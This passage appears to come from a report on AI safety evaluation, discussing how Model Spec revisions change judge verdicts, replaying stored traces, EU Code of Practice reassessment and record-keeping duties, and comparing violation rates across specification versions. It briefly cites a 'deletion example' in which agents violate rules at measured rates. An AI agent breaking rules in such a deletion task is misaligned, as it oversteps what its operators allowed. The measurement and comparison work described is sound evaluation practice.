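The August update to the Model Spec combined wording edits with additions that could change how a judge grades an answer. Comparing the old and new texts does not show which verdicts would change. An evaluator whose specification draws on the Model Spec would have to decide which rules each edit affects, revise those rules and replay the stored traces. The update does not invalidate results for rules it left unchanged.

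### Reassessment under the EU's Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to carry out a full risk management process whenever they make a major deployment decision, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's examples are releasing a new model with systemic risks in the EU and significantly updating an existing one. A major new use of an unchanged model could also involve such a decision, but a gradual shift in how customers use it might not.

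This obligation determines when to reassess a model, but not whether the new scores are comparable with the old ones. A developer could complete the reassessment with a new judge and a revised rule and still be unable to tell whether the model had become safer.

Record-keeping rules may help with replay. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These records make replay possible only if they include the traces themselves and the versions of the specification, adapter and judge.

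Signatories should also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is necessary to reduce risks, except for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". If a developer uses violation rates to show that a model qualifies, it needs results for both models under the same version of the specification. In the deletion example, the developer could not use the old agent's 2.0% under version 1 and the new agent's 2.1% under version 2. It could use the version 2 results for both, which are 2.6% for the old agent and 2.1% for the new one.
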